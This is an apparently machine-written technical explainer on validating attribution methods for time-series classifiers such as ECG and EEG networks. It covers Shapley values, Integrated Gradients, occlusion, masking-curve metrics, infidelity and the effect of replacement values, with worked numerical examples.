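# Validating attribution methods for time-series neural networks without ground truth

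## What an attribution over time steps claims, and why its truth is unknown

Time-series classification assigns a label to a signal, which is a sequence of measurements in time order. Neural networks now do this for electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity), electroencephalograms (EEGs, the same for the brain) and many signals outside medicine. A trained network returns a label and a probability, but no reasons. Attribution methods are meant to supply part of the explanation by scoring how much each time step in a signal contributed to a particular prediction.

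An attribution for a real signal cannot be checked against the correct scores because nobody knows them, so researchers use proxy tests instead. How good a proxy test is depends on what an attribution claims, which is less obvious than it may seem.

### From a signal to a matrix of scores

A signal with M channels and T time steps can be written as an M × T matrix X. In a standard ECG, the channels are twelve leads, each recording the heart from a different angle, and ten seconds at 500 samples a second give 60,000 numbers. The network computes one number per class, and a final step, the softmax, turns these into probabilities that sum to one. An attribution for a class is a second matrix, R, of the same shape as X. The score in R for channel m and time t is the method's estimate of how much the value at that position in X contributed to the probability of the class. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and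 colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, read a positive score as support for the prediction and a negative score as evidence against it.

The least computationally demanding way to fill in R is to use the gradient, the rate at which the class output changes when one input value changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every input. Some methods take its absolute value, and others multiply it by the input value. But a gradient only describes how the output changes very close to the input. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so x gets a score of 0 even though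 it is the only input.

To say that x made a difference at all is to compare x = 2 with something, in this case x = 0. Such a comparison input is a baseline, and it stands for the absence of information. Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the actual input x and adds up the gradients on the way:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

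In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the whole change in the output. In general, the scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness.

Occlusion dispenses with gradients. It overwrites one input value (or a short stretch) with the baseline value and records the fall in the output:

Rᵢ = f(x) − f(x with xᵢ set to baseline)

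Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. Start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their actual values one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes at each switch. The Shapley value of an input is its average change over all possible orders. In the form that Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, give, with N inputs and S running over every set of inputs that leaves out i:

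Rᵢ = Σ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! × [f(S and i present) − f(S present)]

The review *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) treats the Shapley value as occlusion with a much broader set of occluding patterns. Computing it exactly requires all 2ᴺ combinations of the N inputs, which Ancona and colleagues consider feasible only below 20 to 25 inputs. Shapley value sampling therefore averages over a limited number of random input orders.

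Three of these four methods need a baseline, and it is not clear what that should be for signals. Image researchers often use a black image. Schlegel and Keim (2021), in *Time Series Model Attribution Visualizations as Explanations*, point out that it is difficult to define a value that holds no information for time series; earlier experiments used zero, the mean and the inverse of the signal. A long run of zeros is not a neutral baseline for an ECG, because it looks like a heart that has stopped.

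### One recording, four maps

Ancona and colleagues show that occlusion, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input all return the exact Shapley values for a linear model with a zero baseline. The three methods give different attributions for neural networks, because these are not linear.

Turbé and colleagues trained a Transformer, a common network architecture, to recognise right bundle branch block, a delay in the electrical signal to the right side of the heart. They then used four methods to explain its prediction for one patient's ECG: Shapley value sampling, KernelShap (which estimates Shapley values by fitting a regression to the outputs for partly overwritten signals), DeepLift (which passes the difference from a baseline output back through the layers) and DeepLiftShap (a variant of DeepLift that approximates Shapley values). The four maps were "remarkably different",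 even though the network and the recording were the same. Shapley value sampling highlighted one compact region of the trace, while KernelShap's scores were scattered, with no clear region.

Those two methods both estimate Shapley values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the KernelShap regression returns exactly the Shapley values if it is run over every possible combination of inputs. If both methods use the same baseline, any difference between their maps must therefore be estimation error. Attribution methods also disagree on data other than ECGs. Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six methods on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

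A clinician who receives one such map cannot tell that another method would have marked something else, which is the practical reason for validation. The differences among the four maps do not imply that at most one of them is right.

### Two correct answers for one known function

The function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) returns the larger of its two inputs. If both inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, the output is 1. Occluding x₁ gives max(0, 1) = 1, and occluding x₂ gives max(1, 0) = 1. Neither occlusion changes the output, so both occlusion scores are 0.

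Shapley values average each input's contribution over the two possible orders of adding x₁ and x₂. The input added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each input comes first in one order, so both score 0.5.

Both calculations are correct. Occlusion measures how much the output falls when one input alone is removed, which is zero here because the other input keeps the output the same. The Shapley value measures how much an input raises the output on average as inputs are added one at a time. Even though the function is fully known, "how much did x₁ contribute?" has no single answer until someone specifies the comparison. The same problem arises with signals. A ten-second ECG holds around ten heartbeats, and a conduction defect may show in every one. A network that responds to the defect in any beat behaves much like the max function. Overwriting any one beat hardly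 changes the probability, so occlusion gives every beat almost no importance.

One argument against scores of 0 and 0 is that they violate completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the change in output, here from 0 to 1. Ancona and colleagues include completeness in a list of five axioms, along with a zero score for inputs on which the function does not depend and equal scores for interchangeable inputs, and conclude that only Shapley values satisfy all five. But Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that add up gradients along a single path, only Integrated Gradients treats interchangeable inputs alike. The two methods can give different scores. For min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ = 1, x₂ = 3 and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients assigns the entire output to x₁, the smaller input that determines the result, while Shapley values split it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues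 call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

Even after choosing a method, one must choose a baseline, and that choice can change the attribution. Sarpong and Commey apply Integrated Gradients to f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The baseline (0, 0) gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of 0.5 each, while the baseline (1, 0) gives them 0 and 1, because only x₂ changes between that baseline and the input. They conclude that every attribution method depends on such choices, and that it is usually ill-posed to ask which of two conflicting attributions is correct.

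So the true attribution for a deep network is unknown for two reasons. Nobody can tell from the network's weights what it does with a given signal, and anyone who could would still have to choose the comparison. Validation can still be useful, because once the comparison is fixed, scores can be wrong in the way a poor estimate of a Shapley value is wrong. Scores unrelated to the network are wrong whichever comparison is chosen.

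### What an attribution may be compared with

People who read a coloured attribution map over an ECG may want to know what the network used, which parts of the signal distinguish the classes, or whether the map marks what a cardiologist would point to. An attribution can meet one of these standards and fail the others.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show that a model can need an input that is unrelated to the class. Let Y be the class, X₂ a disturbance unrelated to Y, and X₁ = Y − X₂ the recorded value. The best possible model adds its inputs, because X₁ + X₂ = Y. It therefore gives X₂ as much weight as X₁, although X₂ on its own contains no information about the class. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor. In an ECG, the quiet stretch before a heartbeat might contain one, because slow drift in the electrode voltage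 is easy to measure there. A network that subtracts the drift from the beat needs the quiet stretch, even though the stretch has no diagnostic content.

A high score on X₂ is correct if the attribution is meant to show what the model's formula depends on, but a false positive if it is meant to show where the class information lies. Gradients, Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can all give suppressors non-zero scores. Haufe and colleagues count this as a failure, since an explanation that credits suppressors is unreliable for finding disease markers or exposing a confounded dataset. They also doubt that "using a feature" has a clear meaning here. If the disturbance X₂ changes in the world, X₁ changes with it and the output stays the same. The output changes only if someone overwrites X₂ without changing X₁, as happens in occlusion.

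The same choice arises with Shapley values. When an input is treated as absent, its value can be filled in either without regard to the inputs that are present or based on what they imply about it. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tried both methods on a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using survey data on 25,535 people. Body mass index, which the model never received, gets no credit under the first method but some under the second, because it correlates with the inputs the model did receive. Chen and colleagues prefer the first method for explaining a bank's loan decision and the second for finding the genes behind a drug response. Adjacent time steps in a signal tend to be strongly correlated, so the choice probably matters there too.

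The expert's view can differ from both of the others. In many EEG experiments, an arrow tells participants to imagine moving the left or the right hand, and an expert would look for a change of rhythm over the motor cortex. In *Visual cues in MI-BCI induce biases in EEG classification models*, Trocellier, Kojima and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on windows that began when the arrow appeared and on windows of equal length that began half a second later. Both networks were more accurate when the window included the arrow's onset. The attribution maps pointed to early activity further back on the head, most likely the brain's visual response to the arrow. Inferring what a network used from attribution maps is somewhat circular here, but the gain in accuracy is evidence that does not depend on the maps. An attribution that marked the motor rhythm would have misdescribed these networks,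 even though it matched what the expert expected.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the two properties faithfulness and plausibility, terms that have spread from language processing to other fields. An explanation is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model did, and plausible to the extent that it convinces people. For an attribution over a signal, plausibility means agreeing with what an expert would point to. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement, because a person who could see whether an explanation was faithful would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Expert markings also show what a model should do, whereas an explanation has to cover the model's mistakes too.

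Agreement with an expert cannot distinguish a faithful attribution method from one that ignores the network, even if the network is accurate. In the ECG example of Turbé and colleagues, Shapley value sampling highlighted a feature of the waveform that cardiologists check for right bundle branch block. But a method that ignored the network and gave high scores to whatever was tall and steep in the trace would highlight the large spike of each heartbeat, which is where the signs of this condition appear. It would do so for every network, including an untrained one.

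Disagreement between an attribution map and expert knowledge is also hard to interpret. The network of Turbé and colleagues seemed to rely almost entirely on one lead, although common diagnostic criteria involve others as well. The network may really have relied on that lead, or the map may have been wrong. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they turned to axioms because no empirical test they could think of separated faults in the attribution method from faults in the model or side effects of altering the data.

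### The families of proxy test

Axioms still allow several methods, so most researchers also run tests. Masking tests overwrite the time steps with the highest or lowest scores and measure how much the network's output falls. Randomisation tests replace the learned weights or the training labels with random ones and check that the attribution changes. Repetition tests run the explanation again, on the same signal or a slightly altered one, and measure how much the scores change. Comparisons between methods measure how closely different algorithms agree about one prediction. Localisation scores measure the extent to which high scores fall inside a region that somebody marked in advance, such as the part of a heartbeat that a cardiologist considers diagnostic. Tests with planted features insert the class-determining pattern at a known position in a synthetic signal and check whether the high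 scores fall there.

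## Masking time steps in order of importance

If an attribution is right, masking the highest-scoring time steps should change the prediction a lot, and masking the lowest-scoring ones should hardly change it. *A comprehensive analysis of perturbation methods in explainable AI feature attribution validation* (Šimić, Veas and Sabol, 2025) describes tests based on this expectation as the most popular way to estimate an attribution method's faithfulness.

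### From a ranking to a masking curve

Suppose a network gives a signal of 500 time steps a probability of 0.95 for some class. The tester cuts the signal into short regions, averages the attribution scores inside each one and ranks the regions by that average. Šimić and colleagues used regions of either 2.5% or 10% of the signal, which would give 40 or 10 regions here. The tester then masks the top region by overwriting it with a replacement value, such as zero or the mean of the signal, and runs the altered signal through the same network to get a new probability for the original class. The tester repeats this down the ranking, keeping the earlier regions masked. Plotting the probabilities against the number of masked regions gives a masking curve.

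Masking time steps from most to least important is called most-relevant-first (MoRF) order. The tester then restores the original signal and masks in the reverse order, least-relevant-first (LeRF). If the attribution is good, the predicted probability falls early in the MoRF run and stays flat well into the LeRF run. Šimić and colleagues stop each run once half of the signal is masked, because the two runs together then cover all of it. Many testers add a run in random order. If that run lowers the probability as fast as the MoRF run does, the ranking is no better than a random one on this test.

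Some studies record a measure over a whole dataset, such as the AUROC, instead of one probability. The AUROC measures how well a network separates the classes, and guessing gives a value of 0.50. In *Signal or noise?* (2026), which covers ECG networks, masking the 30% of the input that the SmoothGrad method ranked highest lowered the AUROC to about 0.50.

The test comes from image recognition, where Samek and colleagues replaced the pixels of an image with uninformative values, most relevant first, and tracked how the prediction changed (as described by Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025, in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*). Schlegel, Arnout and colleagues (2019) were the first to apply the test to time-series classification, in *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of XAI Methods on Time Series*. They doubted that it would work unchanged on time series,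 because a zero in a sensor signal can itself indicate an anomaly.

Schlegel and colleagues trained networks on ten datasets, including engine and heartbeat recordings, and explained the predictions with five attribution methods. They then altered the time steps whose scores were above a threshold, such as the 90th percentile of the signal. They tried four alterations: setting the value to zero, inverting it (the signal's maximum minus the value), reversing a short stretch starting there, and replacing that stretch with its mean. For comparison, they altered the same number of time steps at random. If the attributions were correct, accuracy should fall most after changes at the high-scoring time steps, and less or not at all after random changes.

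That ordering often did not appear. For the small convolutional networks, inverting random time steps gave an accuracy loss of 0.45 on the paper's normalised scale. Inverting the time steps that plain gradients or DeepLift ranked highest gave the same loss, and two of the other methods gave smaller losses, 0.39 and 0.32. Without the random comparison, a loss of 0.45 would have looked like strong support for the gradients. Replacing stretches of the series with their mean separated the methods from chance better, with a loss of 0.10 for random stretches and between 0.17 and 0.41 for the five attribution methods. On the recurrent networks, none of the four alterations reduced accuracy when applied to DeepLift's choices, but they reduced it by up to 0.23 when applied to random ones.

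Schlegel and colleagues masked each signal only once, so they obtained a single point rather than the curve reported in later studies. Šimić and colleagues object that a single point can miss fluctuations in the curve, which may indicate a poor ranking or an unsuitable replacement value.

### The gap between the two orders

There are several ways to turn masking curves into one number. A catalogue by the German research centre DFKI lists the area over the curve, the area under it and the area between the two orders. The area between them is the degradation score, which Schulz and colleagues introduced for images. Baer and colleagues write it, for m masking steps, as

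DS = (1/m) Σ (LeRFᵢ − MoRFᵢ)

Suppose masking the most relevant regions first lowers the probability of the predicted class to 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30 after one, two and three steps, while masking the least relevant regions first lowers it to 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The gaps between the two orders are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.50, and their mean, 0.417, is the degradation score. The score ranges from −1 to 1. It is zero when the two orders lower the probability equally on average, and negative when masking the supposedly unimportant regions first lowers it more.

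A good attribution can get a modest score. If a network recognises a conduction defect from any one of ten heartbeats, a perfect ranking puts all ten beats at the top, but the predicted probability of the defect stays high until the tester has masked the last of them. Šimić and colleagues saw a milder version of this in engine recordings, where the network needed fewer time steps to recognise a faulty engine than a healthy one, and the scores for faulty engines were higher. Degradation scores are therefore much more useful for comparing attributions of the same predictions by the same network than for comparing one network or dataset with another.

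Many studies have reported only the most-relevant-first curve. In *Perturbation Effect*, Šimić, Sabol and Veas (2022) argued from experiments on time series that this is misleading, and they explained why in a 2025 paper. One replacement value pushed a signal so far from the training data that the probability fell from 1 to 0 after a single region was masked. The ranking had little to do with this fall, since the least-relevant-first curve also collapsed after two regions. The most-relevant-first curve alone would have made the attribution look excellent.

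Weak attributions are also hard to recognise from one masking order. Random scores produce a most-relevant-first curve that declines slowly and looks plausible, and only a matching decline in the least-relevant-first curve reveals that the ranking is uninformative. An attribution may also find the right regions but rank them as least relevant. Its most-relevant-first curve then looks worse than random but doesn't show why. A clearly negative degradation score suggests that the ranking is backwards, and the user can correct it by reversing the order.

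### Early gaps and consistent gaps

The degradation score treats a gap at the last masking step like a gap at the first. Šimić and colleagues think early gaps matter more, because they depend on the regions that the attribution ranks as most and least important of all. Their Decaying Degradation Score multiplies each gap by a weight that shrinks with the cube of the remaining distance:

DDS = Σ (LeRFᵢ − MoRFᵢ) × ((n − i + 1)/n)³

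The 2025 version divides this sum by its largest possible value, so the score again lies between −1 and 1. If the unmasked signal, where the curves coincide, counts as the first of the n points, then n = 4 in the example above and the three gaps are weighted 27 : 8 : 1. The score is (27 × 0.30 + 8 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.50) / 36 = 0.339. If the gaps came in the opposite order, with 0.50 first and 0.30 last, the plain degradation score would still be 0.417, but the weighted score would be 0.483. The choice of cubed weights is a matter of judgement, and squared weights would give 0.357 for the original order.

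An average over many signals can hide that a method works very well on some and fails on the rest. The Perturbation Effect Size of Šimić and colleagues therefore uses only the sign of each gap. It is the share of signals with a positive gap minus the share with a negative one, so 90 positive and 10 negative gaps out of 100 give 0.8. Because it ignores the size of the gaps, it can be high even when masking has almost no effect, for example when a replacement value barely alters the signal but produces tiny positive gaps almost everywhere.

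The Consistency-Magnitude-Index of 2025 combines the two:

CMI = 2 / (1/|DDS| + 1/|PES|), or 0 if DDS and PES have opposite signs

This index is the harmonic mean of the absolute values of DDS and PES, so it stays low if either is low. With a DDS of 0.05 and a PES of 0.8, it is 0.094, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.425. Using absolute values is a weakness because an attribution that reverses the ranking on nearly every signal, making both DDS and PES large and negative, gets the same index as one that ranks correctly. Šimić and colleagues reason that such an attribution still separates relevant from irrelevant regions. But a reader of the published map would look in the wrong places, and would have to check the signs of DDS and PES to find out.

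As a check, Šimić and colleagues computed the index for an untrained network, which has learned nothing for an attribution to reveal. The highest value for any combination of attribution method and replacement value was 0.0059, compared with 0.4507 for the trained network. Masking alone therefore does not produce a high index, but this check does not test whether the index ranks attribution methods correctly for a trained network.

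Since one replacement value may be unsuitable, they also recommend ranking the attribution methods with several replacements and averaging the ranks. Each replacement is weighted by the square of the best index that any method reached with it. In their worked example, the best index was 0.451 with the signal's mean and 0.049 with random noise, so the noise ranking gets about 1% of the total weight. The procedure is somewhat circular, because a replacement counts as suitable if some attribution method does well with it, and it then helps to decide which method does well.

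Šimić and colleagues applied this procedure to five datasets and five kinds of network. Ten attribution methods, including random scores as a control, worked with every network. The random scores ranked last or nearly last everywhere, as they should. Occlusion had the best average rank on four of the five kinds of network. DeepLift's average rank ranged from 1.8 on one convolutional design to 8.1 on a Transformer, so a method that passes the test on one network may fail it on another. Occlusion's success deserves some caution because it computes its scores in much the way the masking test computes its result, which gives it an advantage.

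### Predicted change against observed change

Every measure so far uses an attribution only as a ranking. Multiplying all the scores by ten would leave the masking curves as they were. Infidelity, a measure by Yeh and colleagues, uses the numbers themselves. The tester subtracts a random perturbation I from the signal, adds up what the attribution scores imply for the output, and compares this with what the network does. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give a formula that becomes, with R for the attribution scores and f for the network's output:

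Infidelity = average over I of ( Σ RᵢIᵢ − [f(x) − f(x − I)] )²

The sum is the predicted fall, and the square bracket is the observed fall. Low values are good. The formula treats each score as a change in output per unit of input, so scores that give an input's whole contribution, as in Integrated Gradients, must first be divided by the difference between input and baseline. If the only perturbation replaces the entire signal with the baseline, zero infidelity amounts to completeness. With other perturbations, zero infidelity is a stricter condition that depends on which perturbations the tester draws.

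A related measure uses the correlation between summed scores and observed falls instead of the squared error. The correlation is unaffected if all the scores are ten times too large, but it still depends on their proportions.

Infidelity and a ranking test can rank two attributions in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues construct a model with four inputs, each on or off, whose output is 20 when all are on. Switching off a single input lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1. Let attribution A be (12, 3, 2, 1) and attribution B be (2, 1, 4, 3). If the tester switches off one input at a time, A's values equal the falls in output, so its infidelity is 0, while B's infidelity is (10² + 2² + 2² + 2²)/4 = 28.

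Masking the two highest-ranked inputs together lowers the output by 14 for A, which ranks the first and second inputs highest, and by 19 for B, which ranks the third and fourth highest. B therefore does better on the ranking test. The third and fourth inputs largely substitute for each other, so masking either one alone lowers the output only slightly, while masking both lowers it much more. Adding pairs to the perturbations would reveal the problem with A, which predicts that masking the third and fourth inputs together lowers the output by 3 instead of 19.

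Shanklin and colleagues do not think such conflicts come from faulty measurement. An attribution can be read in different ways, and the right test depends on the reading. Someone who reads it as a forecast of what happens when one value changes should use infidelity with single-value perturbations, while someone who reads it as a shortlist of the values the prediction depends on should mask those values.

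### Contributions that cancel

Masking several values together can also cancel their effects when some support the prediction and others count against it. Suppose that four time steps contribute +3, −3, +1 and +1 to the output, and that these contributions add up. An attribution that correctly ranks them by size puts +3 and −3 at the top, but masking both leaves the output unchanged. If an attribution wrongly puts the two +1 steps at the top, masking them changes the output by 2, so this attribution scores better on any test that compares the output before and after masking.

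Jang, Kim and Yang (2025), in *TIMING*, argue that this flaw has distorted recent research on time series, because it rewards methods that put contributions with the same sign together at the top. They propose to mask one value at a time, in order of absolute attribution, and to add up the size of every change along the way. Their Cumulative Prediction Difference (CPD) is

CPD = Σ ‖F(xₖ) − F(xₖ₊₁)‖₁, for k = 0 to K − 1

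where xₖ is the signal with the k highest-ranked values masked, F returns the probabilities of all classes, and the double bars mean that the absolute changes in those probabilities are added together. In the example, masking +3 moves the output by 3 and masking −3 moves it back by 3. The steps sum to 6 for the correct ranking, and to 1 + 1 = 2 for the wrong one. With two classes, every change in one probability is matched by an equal change in the other, so CPD counts it twice.

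Cumulative Prediction Preservation (CPP) is the same sum with the lowest-ranked values masked first. A low CPP is good, because masking values that an attribution rates as unimportant should change the output very little. With two values masked in the example, the correct ranking gives a CPP of 2 and the wrong one gives 6.

Jang and colleagues tried the new measures on MIMIC-III, a database of intensive-care records. A small recurrent network used 48 hours of 32 clinical measurements from each of 22,988 admissions to predict whether the patient would die in hospital. The researchers compared Integrated Gradients, three recent time-series methods that require extra training to find the important values (Extrmask, ContraLSP and TimeX++), and TIMING, the new attribution method the paper is named after.

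TIMING changes the path that Integrated Gradients follows. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients scales the entire record down together, which preserves the relations between neighbouring values but produces intermediate signals unlike any in the training data. TIMING keeps randomly chosen segments at their real values while scaling down the rest, and averages over many such choices. Unlike Integrated Gradients, it does not satisfy completeness. The results below use zero as the replacement value.

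| Attribution used for the ranking | Share of predictions unchanged after masking 10% (lower is better) | CPD over 50 masked values (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients, signed scores | 0.855 | 0.248 |
| Integrated Gradients, absolute scores | 0.974 | 0.342 |
| TIMING | 0.975 | 0.366 |
| Extrmask | 0.930 | 0.204 |
| ContraLSP | 0.981 | 0.013 |
| TimeX++ | 0.991 | 0.027 |

The two rows for Integrated Gradients use the same attributions. Ranking by signed score masks only values that support the prediction and flips 14.5% of the predictions. Ranking by absolute size masks both supporting and opposing values and flips 2.6%. Keeping the sign was enough for Integrated Gradients to beat every recent method on the older measure. This is good evidence that the measure depends on whether the masked values have the same sign, and not only on the quality of the scores.

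On CPD, Integrated Gradients by absolute size beats the three recent methods by many times the standard error. TIMING's lead over Integrated Gradients is much less certain, at 0.024 with a standard error of 0.021 on each score. TIMING's lead was larger on some other datasets, such as simulated boiler faults, where it scored 1.578 against 0.752.

The older measure is still useful, however. When 20% of the values were masked, the network's confidence in its prediction fell by an average of 0.234 using Extrmask's ranking and 0.004 using TIMING's. A doctor who wants to know which measurements together support a prediction of death has reason to prefer the ranking that lowers confidence more. CPD is suited to finding the values with large effects in either direction.

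### What summing the steps leaves open

Jang and colleagues warn that alternating between positive and negative values in the masking order inflates CPD, and that nobody should use the signs to arrange the order. The inflation occurs because probabilities level off near 0 and 1. For example, suppose a network uses the logistic function to turn a sum of contributions into a probability, and four values contribute +3, +3, −3 and −3. The sum is 0, so the probability is 0.5. Masking both positive values and then both negative ones takes the probability to 0.047, 0.002, back to 0.047 and back to 0.5, a total movement of about 1.00. Masking a positive value, a negative one, a positive one and a negative one moves it between 0.5 and 0.047 four times, for a total of 1.81. Both orders are correct rankings by size, because all four contributions are equally large.

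CPD adds up the changes in the output at each masking step, whatever causes them. If the replacement values disturb the output at every step, CPD will be high even for a random ranking. Any measure that masks in only one order has this weakness, so a tester also has to check CPP to see whether masking the low-ranked values changes the output just as much.

Redundant values also remain a problem. In Shanklin and colleagues' four-input model, the output falls at every step, so the stepwise sum equals the total fall and is again 14 for attribution A and 19 for attribution B. Summing the steps changes the result only where the masking curve changes direction. For the network that needs just one of ten heartbeats, a test that stops after masking a fixed number of values may end before the output changes.

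The choice of replacement value also affects the new measures. When Jang and colleagues replaced 10% of the MIMIC-III values with zeros, TIMING scored 0.597, Integrated Gradients 0.549 and GradSHAP, a related gradient method, 0.522. When they used average values instead, TIMING and GradSHAP both scored 0.250 and Integrated Gradients 0.243. Integrated Gradients and TIMING both compute their scores by shrinking values towards zero, so masking with zeros may favour them, much as masking tests may favour occlusion.

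Finally, CPD can disagree with the known answer in synthetic data. Jang and colleagues also used Switch-Feature, a synthetic dataset in which a hidden state determines which of three channels sets the label at each moment. TIMING had the highest CPD there, 0.208, and ContraLSP had one of the lower scores, 0.158. But on a 0-to-1 measure of how many of the truly informative values an attribution recovers, ContraLSP scored 0.851 and TIMING 0.434. Jang and colleagues reply that a network need not rely on the values that generated the label, so an attribution can be faithful to the network and still miss them. That is a fair point, but it could equally be used to defend a poor attribution unless there is separate evidence of what the network uses.

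## How the replacement value changes the verdict

A masking test is meant to show what a network does without certain time steps. But a network built for 500 values needs 500 values, so the tester cannot delete a time step and has to replace its value instead. The network processes the replacement like any other measurement. A run of zeros may resemble a disconnected sensor, and a burst of noise may resemble a faulty machine. A fall in the output therefore combines the effect of removing the old values with the effect of adding the new ones, and a masking curve does not separate them.

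### Six ways to overwrite a time step

Baer and colleagues compared six replacements from earlier studies, using signals normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the formula for each replacement and applies it to two time steps of an invented signal whose values range from −2 to 3.

| Replacement | New value x′ᵢ | A peak of 2.5 becomes | A value of 0 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
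| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Local mean | mean of xⱼ for j from i − k + 1 to i, with k = 10% of the signal | the mean of the stretch ending at the peak | the mean of the stretch ending there |
| Gaussian noise | random draw from N(mean(x), std(x)) | usually between −1 and 1 | usually between −1 and 1 |
| Uniform noise | random draw between min(x) and max(x) | anything from −2 to 3 | anything from −2 to 3 |
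| Sign flip | −xᵢ | −2.5 | 0 |
| Inversion | max(x) − xᵢ | 0.5 | 3 |

Zero is the average of a normalised signal, so replacing values with zero flattens peaks and troughs but barely changes values already near zero. Replacing values with the local mean removes fast changes and keeps slow ones. If a signal oscillates many times within the averaging window, its local mean is close to zero and the two replacements have nearly the same effect. If the signal stays on a high plateau, the local mean preserves the plateau, while zero replacement makes the replaced section drop to zero.

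Gaussian noise has the same average and spread as the signal, but its neighbouring values are unrelated, so a smooth curve becomes jagged. Uniform noise is even rougher because it produces extreme values as often as ordinary ones. In the example, its standard deviation is 5/√12, or about 1.44.

The sign flip turns the masked part upside down but keeps its rhythm, which a network might still recognise. Inversion also turns it upside down, but then adds the signal's maximum. In the example, the inverted values average 3, which is three standard deviations above normal and as high as the original signal's highest peak. Such a change can disturb the network wherever it is made. Baer and colleagues compared attribution methods on FordA, a set of engine recordings, using a degradation score, which is the average gap between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first masking curves. No method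 scored above 0.018 with inversion, while the best score was 0.205 when masked values were replaced with zero.

### Label changes under sixteen replacements

*A Deep Dive into Perturbations as Evaluation Technique for Time Series XAI* (Schlegel and Keim, 2023) tested 16 replacements with seven attribution methods. Nine changed single time steps, for example to zero, to the highest or lowest value in the dataset, or to a value outside the dataset's range. The other seven overwrote a stretch as long as 10% of the signal. *An Empirical Study of Explainable AI Techniques on Deep Learning Models* (2020) gives the reason for using stretches, which is that changes to single time steps do not test whether a network has learned isolated values or relations over time.

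Schlegel and Keim trained small convolutional networks and explained the networks' predictions for the training signals. They then overwrote the highest-scoring time steps, starting with the top 1% and going up to the top 75%, until the predicted label changed. The more labels changed, the better they judged the attribution to be.

FordA has 3,601 training signals in two classes. For every attribution method except occlusion, each of the nine single-step replacements changed between 1,743 and 1,746 labels. These results are too similar to distinguish DeepLift from plain gradients.

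Masking changed the labels of 48.4% of the signals, close to the smaller class's share of 48.7% by Baer and colleagues' count. On FordB, a similar engine dataset, most single-step replacements changed 1,777 of 3,636 labels (48.9%), and the smaller class makes up 48.8%. Masking probably changed the label of nearly every signal in one class and left the other class's labels unchanged. Signals that consist mostly of zeros look much alike, so a network is likely to give them all the same label, and those that already had that label don't change. With two classes of equal size, the share of changed labels can therefore stay near half however good the attributions are.

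Baer and colleagues summarise these results as at most 60% of samples changing label on most datasets. This holds for FordA, where at most 2,088 samples (58%) changed label. On FordB, 13 of the 16 replacements changed fewer than 60% of the labels, but overwriting stretches with zero or with a mean changed up to 95%. On ElectricDevices, which has seven classes, the maximum was 99.8%.

A high count of changed labels does not necessarily mean the attribution is good. On FordB, most of the labels changed only after the tester replaced a large part of the signal, so replacing the highest-ranked time steps alone was not enough. Schlegel and Keim also liken replacing time steps with values below the dataset's range to an adversarial attack, which uses an input constructed to mislead a network. These replacements changed many FordA labels but revealed little about how the network treats ordinary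 signals.

The best attribution method also changed with the replacement. When single time steps in FordA were set to zero, occlusion led with 2,029 changed labels. When whole stretches were set to a value below the dataset's range, plain gradients led with 2,088 and occlusion came last with 1,639. Schlegel and Keim advise testers to use several replacements and aggregate the results.

### Opposite scores for the same attribution

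Baer and colleagues used degradation scores instead of label counts. They used four datasets from the UCR archive, a public collection of time-series datasets, namely FordA, FordB, ElectricDevices and Wafer (sensor readings from semiconductor production). They trained two widely used convolutional architectures, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Test accuracy ranged from about 0.70 on ElectricDevices to 0.998 on Wafer.

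For 300 test signals per class, they explained the predicted label with five attribution methods: plain gradients, Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the signal), GradSHAP and occlusion. They masked 2% of the signal at a time, in both orders, until half of it was gone. Occlusion, Integrated Gradients and GradSHAP tended to score highest, and plain gradients often scored around zero or below. The results for ResNet on Wafer show how far this picture depends on the replacement:

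| Replacement | Gradients | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | GradSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −0.060 | −0.105 | 0.006 | 0.084 | −0.164 |
| Uniform noise | −0.011 | 0.012 | 0.035 | 0.019 | 0.034 |
| Sign flip | −0.020 | 0.012 | 0.013 | 0.011 | 0.021 |
| Inversion | 0.022 | 0.065 | 0.037 | 0.043 | 0.139 |
| Zero | −0.019 | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 0.138 |
| Local mean | 0.117 | 0.198 | 0.013 | 0.172 | 0.329 |

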